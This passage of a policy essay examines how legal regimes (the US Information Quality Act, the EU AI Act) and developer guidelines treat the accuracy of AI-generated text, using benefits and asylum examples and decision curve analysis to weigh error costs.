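US federal agencies also have to consider how influential their published information will be. As the Information Quality Act of 2000 required, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidelines in 2002 on the quality of this information. All of it must be objective, which means accurate, reliable and unbiased in both substance and presentation. The standard is stricter for "influential" information, which is likely to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions. If influential information is scientific, financial or statistical, agencies must generally disclose enough about their data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results.

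OMB later required agencies to arrange especially demanding peer review for scientific assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, and for some that are novel or controversial. The requirement does not set how many errors an agency may make.

The OMB guidelines also measure influence by the effect on policy and business rather than the harm to one person, and they exclude documents that agencies distribute only to decide individual cases. An AI-written report on fraud across a benefits programme might therefore have to meet the stricter standard, while an AI summary that led an agency to refuse one claimant would fall outside the guidelines.

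People affected by an error can ask the agency to correct it, but they may have no remedy in court if it refuses. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt producers' trade association challenged government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. A federal appeals court held that the association couldn't sue because the Information Quality Act gave it no legal right to accurate information.

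### The EU's "appropriate level of accuracy"

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their use. Developers must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Under Article 9, they must test each system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand to suit its purpose.

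A system can count as high-risk because of what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and producing credit scores that could keep someone from getting a loan. Other systems qualify because they are safety components of regulated products, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk just because someone could use it for one of these tasks. But if a benefits agency adapted an ordinary chatbot to assess who is eligible, the agency could take on the developer's legal duties, including the one on accuracy.

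The Act exempts some systems used in these areas if they don't pose a significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people can't be exempted. A developer might argue that summarising an asylum interview is preparatory work and that Article 15 therefore doesn't apply. The developer would have to document that conclusion, and whether it was right would depend partly on how caseworkers used the summary.

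Article 15 isn't in force yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last revised in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as CV sorting, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

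The delay happened partly because technical standards weren't ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, they had published one standard, on how developers should manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

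A developer that follows one of these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the system falls short has to show why. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each standard, and the presumption applies only once the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a developer has to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate".

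Accuracy will have its own standard. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as a document for AI systems in any sector. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on DIN's version, two days after the accuracy rules were originally due to take effect.

The finished standard may not contain a required error rate either. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre accepts that the standards may not be able to prescribe measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. They would mainly require developers to show that the measures and thresholds they chose are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". More specific standards may help with some types of system, including ones that process language.

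### A number or a justification?

None of these regimes specifies how many errors an AI system may make. They differ more in when they apply and in who must show that the output or procedure was good enough.

| Regime | What triggers it | What it requires | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK equivalent | Handling personal data | Data accurate enough for the purpose | The organisation responsible for the data |
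| FDA draft guidance | AI evidence for a decision about a drug | Stronger evidence as model risk rises | The company relying on the evidence |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A report for credit, insurance, jobs or similar decisions | Reasonable procedures for maximum possible accuracy | The consumer shows the error; courts differ on who must prove whether the procedures were reasonable |
| Information Quality Act | A federal agency publishing information | Objectivity, and reproducible results if influential | The agency before publication; usually the person seeking a correction afterwards |
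| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A listed high-risk use or a regulated product | An appropriate, declared level of accuracy | The developer |

A list of uses is easier to apply than a case-by-case assessment, because a company can check whether its product is listed. But a list can treat very different decisions alike. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the same accuracy rule covers a report used for a store card and one used for a mortgage. FDA's approach can distinguish between such cases, but the company has to assess each one and has an incentive to rate its own model's influence as low.

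A duty to justify an error rate also achieves little unless somebody checks the justification. The FDA can examine a company's evidence when it decides on a drug. For most of the uses listed in the AI Act, apart from some biometric systems, developers will assess their own compliance before they sell a system, and an authority may look at the paperwork only after a complaint. Data-protection regulators also mostly step in afterwards.

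Regulators can set numerical accuracy standards when a task is narrow and its answers can be checked reliably. In FDA's guidance on blood glucose meters, the recommended accuracy depends on the decisions the readings inform, and any competent laboratory can test whether a meter meets it. The guidance recommends that 95% of a home meter's readings fall within 15% of a laboratory's result. For meters that hospital staff use, the margin is 12%, except at low glucose levels.

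A summary can't be checked against a laboratory result, and the ICO warns that for some tasks a "ground truth" may be unattainable. But an agency could measure part of a summary's accuracy by listing the facts that matter most in an asylum claim, having specialists mark them in a sample of transcripts, and counting how many the summaries leave out. No regulator could write a single list that covers every use of a language model, which is a good reason to make developers and deployers choose their own measures.

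Once a developer has declared a figure, others can test it. Suppose a developer states that its tool omits a listed fact from no more than 1% of summaries. An authority checks 500 randomly chosen summaries and finds omissions in 15, or 3%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding that many would be less than one in a thousand, so the authority could reasonably conclude that the declared figure was wrong. If it found five, the tool would be performing as declared, but the authority would still have to decide whether leaving a crucial fact out of one asylum summary in a hundred was appropriate.

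## Who sets the cost of an error, and whose losses count?

If one asylum summary in a hundred leaves out a crucial fact, whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm the omissions do. The developer, the agency and the applicant know different things about that harm and have different reasons to overstate or understate it.

### Who knows what the text is for

A developer seldom knows what people will do with its model's output. Many customers send requests to a model from their own software. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that in such cases a model can't know whether there is a separate end user or what that person does with its answers. The model could ask, but often only a program would receive the question.

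A deployer knows more, but it often benefits from calling the use low-stakes. Colorado's law exempts tools that only summarise or draft for human review, and the EU's AI Act exempts some preparatory work. An agency that describes its summaries as background reading may therefore avoid requirements that would apply if it said caseworkers relied on them. The description may be sincere, since managers can intend caseworkers to read the whole transcript and fail to notice that, three months later, most read only the summary.

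People also reuse text. A caseworker might paste two sentences from a summary into a refusal letter, and a colleague might copy the letter into the appeal file. A judge could then read a claim about the applicant that nobody has checked against the transcript.

Even rare reuse can matter more than the intended use. Suppose a summary is meant only to help caseworkers navigate a file, and a wrong statement does as much harm as a right one does good. The confidence threshold for making a statement without a warning is then 50%. Now suppose one summary in 20 is used in a decision where a wrong statement does 99 times as much harm and a right one does the same good as before. The average harm from a wrong statement is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.9 times the good from a right one, so the threshold rises to 5.9 / 6.9, or about 86%.

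An agency could estimate how often people reuse the summaries by searching its decision letters for phrases from them. A label such as "for orientation only" would also help, but only if people copied it along with the text.

### When the agency gains from a mistake

A deployer that knows exactly how it will use an output may still be the wrong body to set the error cost. Suppose a benefit is worth £5,000 a year. A wrongful approval costs the agency £5,000, but a wrongful refusal saves it £5,000 unless the claimant appeals. If each successful appeal costs £2,000 to handle, on top of the £5,000 benefit, wrongful refusals save the agency money overall unless more than 71% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and win. If few appeal, an agency that considered only its budget would gain by refusing everyone, so its confidence threshold for refusal would be zero and it wouldn't need the tool.

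The claimant can lose much more than £5,000, because missed rent can lead to eviction. Officials often care about that, and the law requires them to pay people who qualify, but the claimant's loss from eviction still doesn't appear in the agency's accounts. If the agency paid compensation, some of that loss would appear, but only for claimants who found out about the mistake.

Claimants aren't neutral either. Someone who expects to qualify has little reason to worry about wrongful approvals, even if these leave less money for other people.

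Even adding up everyone's losses requires someone to decide what to include. When an ineligible person receives £5,000, taxpayers lose £5,000 and that person gains it. The mistake costs £5,000 if only the taxpayers' loss counts, but almost nothing if the recipient's gain counts too. Most voters probably wouldn't count the gain of someone who lied on the form, but they might feel differently about someone who misread it. Because this choice is political, there is good reason for a legislature or regulator to set and publish at least a range for the error cost, instead of leaving it to the agency or its software supplier.

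### Small errors in large numbers

Small errors can add up to a lot of harm when a model serves millions of people. Suppose a tool writes 10 million letters a year and gives the wrong office address in 1% of them, and each mistake wastes £5 worth of somebody's time. The total loss is £500,000 a year, as much as ten mistakes that each cost a family £50,000.

That total should affect how much the agency spends to improve the tool. A repair costing £300,000 is worthwhile for 10 million letters, but not for 10,000, where the errors waste only £500. The number of letters doesn't by itself change the confidence threshold for including an address, because the benefit of correct addresses grows as fast as the harm of wrong ones.

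The threshold does change if the errors make each other worse. A model may repeat the same mistake, whereas clerks tend to make different ones. If 100,000 people turn up at the same wrong office within a week, the queue also delays everyone who should be there. The gradual damage to public knowledge that worries Wachter and colleagues would be another example. An agency that considered only what each letter's recipient might lose would underestimate the losses from an error.

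There is also a moral objection to adding up the losses. A hundred thousand people who each waste time worth £5 lose as much in total as ten families who each lose £50,000. It is far from obvious that an agency with enough money to prevent only one of these losses should be indifferent between them.

### Choosing a tool without agreeing on the costs

People who disagree about costs can sometimes agree on which tool to use. Doctors can check for this with decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, standard statistics don't directly show whether a medical test is worth using, and a full analysis of every cost is too unwieldy for routine work.

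*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the method's statistics, gives the example of two models that predict prostate cancer. One was better at ranking men with cancer as higher risk than men without it (0.67 against 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than chance), but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model to use.

Decision curve analysis instead calculates a tool's net benefit at each confidence threshold *t*:

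net benefit = true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The true-positive and false-positive counts are shares of all cases. For the two eligibility tools, a true positive is an ineligible claimant whom the tool flags, and a false positive is an eligible claimant whom it flags.

The weight *t* / (1 − *t*), inferred from the confidence threshold *t*, is the loss from a wrongful refusal divided by the gain from a correct one. Someone who refuses a claim only when 90% sure treats a wrongful refusal as nine times as bad as a wrongful approval.

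Asking how sure someone should be before acting is useful because people usually can't measure the gain and the loss. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* makes this point about medical decisions. A welfare adviser who can't quantify the harm of a wrongful refusal may still be able to say how sure an official should be before refusing.

The table gives the net benefit of acting on each tool's flags. Approving everyone has a net benefit of 0.

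| Confidence required to refuse | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.080 | 0.058 | −0.600 |
| 60% | 0.040 | 0.058 | −1.000 |
| 75% | −0.080 | 0.055 | −2.200 |
| 90% | −0.560 | 0.046 | −7.000 |

At 90%, using Tool 2 is as good as correctly refusing 4.6 ineligible claimants per 100 claims without refusing anyone wrongly, while Tool 1 does much more harm than good.

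The two tools are equally good at a cost ratio of 1.28, which corresponds to a threshold of 1.28 / 2.28, or about 0.56. Tool 1 is better below that threshold and Tool 2 is better above it, so the parties only have to agree on whether their threshold is above or below 0.56.

If the agency refused claims when it was only 40% sure the claimant didn't qualify, and a tenants' charity wanted it to be 95% sure, they would still disagree, but the agency would have to defend a clear position. A 40% threshold implies that leaving an entitled person without money is only two thirds as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify.

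Flores and colleagues favour this kind of evaluation partly because the usual measures include assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, which nobody has chosen deliberately. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can kill, and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. By their calculation, judging a test by accuracy treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death. It is half rather than equal because a patient whose cancer is missed also avoids the treatment. The measure behind the scores of 0.67 and 0.61 in the other prostate example has a stranger flaw, because it weights errors by the spread of the model's own risk scores. The importance of a missed cancer therefore depends on the model instead of on any patient.

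Their proposal to average losses over a plausible range of thresholds works well for one person who is unsure which threshold to use, but less well for two parties who disagree. Tool 1 has a slightly lower average loss over thresholds from 40% to 70%, even though someone who needs to be 70% sure would do better to approve every claim than to act on its flags. The average gives each threshold equal weight, which is itself a decision about whose view counts.

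Decision curves are easier to apply in medicine than in a benefits office. A patient faces both the danger of a missed cancer and the harm of needless treatment, so it makes sense to ask that patient for a threshold. In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal harms the claimant, but a wrongful approval loses the agency money. The method also assumes that an agency can decide each claim separately. If the agency can hold only 500 interviews a month, it has to choose which 500 people to interview, and Flores and colleagues recommend other measures for that.

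Interviewing flagged claimants could also settle the dispute, because an eligible claimant who is wrongly flagged would then lose an afternoon instead of the rent money. If interviews always reveal who is eligible, interviewing the people Tool 1 flags is better than interviewing those Tool 2 flags as long as one interview costs the agency and the claimant together less than about 56% of the cost of a wrongful approval. The two sides might agree on whether an interview costs less than that much sooner than they agree on the cost of an eviction.

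### What developers tell their models

Developers have started to write down how the stakes should affect their models' answers. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does, and to be more cautious when a wrong answer could cause serious loss or injury. In one example, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, and the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. In another, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, and the model should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing that it is ibuprofen.

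OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order is consistent with a standard that depends on the decision, but it can't determine how confident a model should be before it answers, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The models were supposed to avoid percentages unless asked, so a user who needed to be 90% sure would have had to request a number.

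In that version, the harm to consider when deciding whether to mention uncertainty was harm "to the user". In a benefits office, the user is the caseworker, who loses very little when a claimant is wrongly denied benefits.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The values that now organise the Model Spec include minimising harm, honesty and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Under these values, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, be truthful about what they are uncertain of, and attend to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people include the claimant as well as the caseworker, but the description doesn't settle how much weight each should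 get.

A deployer keeps a lot of control over how much an error counts. Most of OpenAI's rules for its models are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should instead raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person. Presumably, then, a model could remind a caseworker that somebody might lose their home because of a refusal, but the agency would decide how much that mattered.

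Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, generally favours judgement over fixed rules. It makes exceptions where errors would be severe, where judgement may be unreliable, and where the lack of a firm rule would reward manipulation. A deployer that understates the stakes to get a more compliant answer is a fair example of such manipulation.

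Askell and colleagues also distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider. A claimant who never sees the conversation could belong to the second group. They also write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically "safe", so Claude shouldn't assume that declining to answer does no harm. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic lists calibration among the qualities that make up honesty.

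OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its document, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of Anthropic's. In experiments, several models hardly changed how often they answered when the prompt stated a much larger penalty for mistakes. A model also has to rely on the deployer's description of the stakes. Written guidance may improve a model's answers, but an agency can't use that guidance as evidence that a summary is accurate enough to base a refusal on.

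### A common minimum with stricter tiers

One compromise is to penalise negligent falsehoods in every use, as Evans and colleagues propose, and add stricter requirements for a list of serious decisions, such as refusing benefits or deciding asylum claims. For these decisions, the deployer would also have to measure each serious kind of error, including omissions, and keep it below a published limit. Anyone who wanted to reuse text produced for an unlisted use in a listed decision would first have to check it against the stricter standard.

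Agreeing on which errors are worse may be easier than agreeing on their exact costs. In UtilityBench, students and language models broadly agreed on which mistakes were worse (a correlation of 0.71), but the students, unlike agencies, had nothing to gain from their answers.

People who want a single standard can object that tiers bring back the incentive to understate the stakes. If the stricter tests cost £200,000 and a regulator catches one false description in 20, the fine would have to be more than £4 million for honesty to be cheaper. Readers may also not know which tier a text belongs to. John's case for a fixed standard depends on the public being able to tell how strong the evidence behind an announcement is, and tiers would make that harder. A regulator could reduce both problems by treating any text about a named person's entitlements as high-stakes unless the deployer showed otherwise,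 though this would make some harmless paperwork more expensive.

People who want the decision to set the standard can object that a minimum blocks useful guesses. A gardener who asks what is eating the lettuces would rather hear an answer with a 40% chance of being right than nothing. But the system could meet the minimum by saying "possibly slugs". The objection is stronger when software must assign a single label without a qualifier, as when a program sorts a million holiday photographs.

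Tiers are also crude. Suppose the stricter tier requires 90% confidence. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer with an 85% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, but the rule would exclude it. The same rule would allow answers that are far too risky when a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. More tiers would fit the decisions better but give agencies and claimants more boundaries to dispute.
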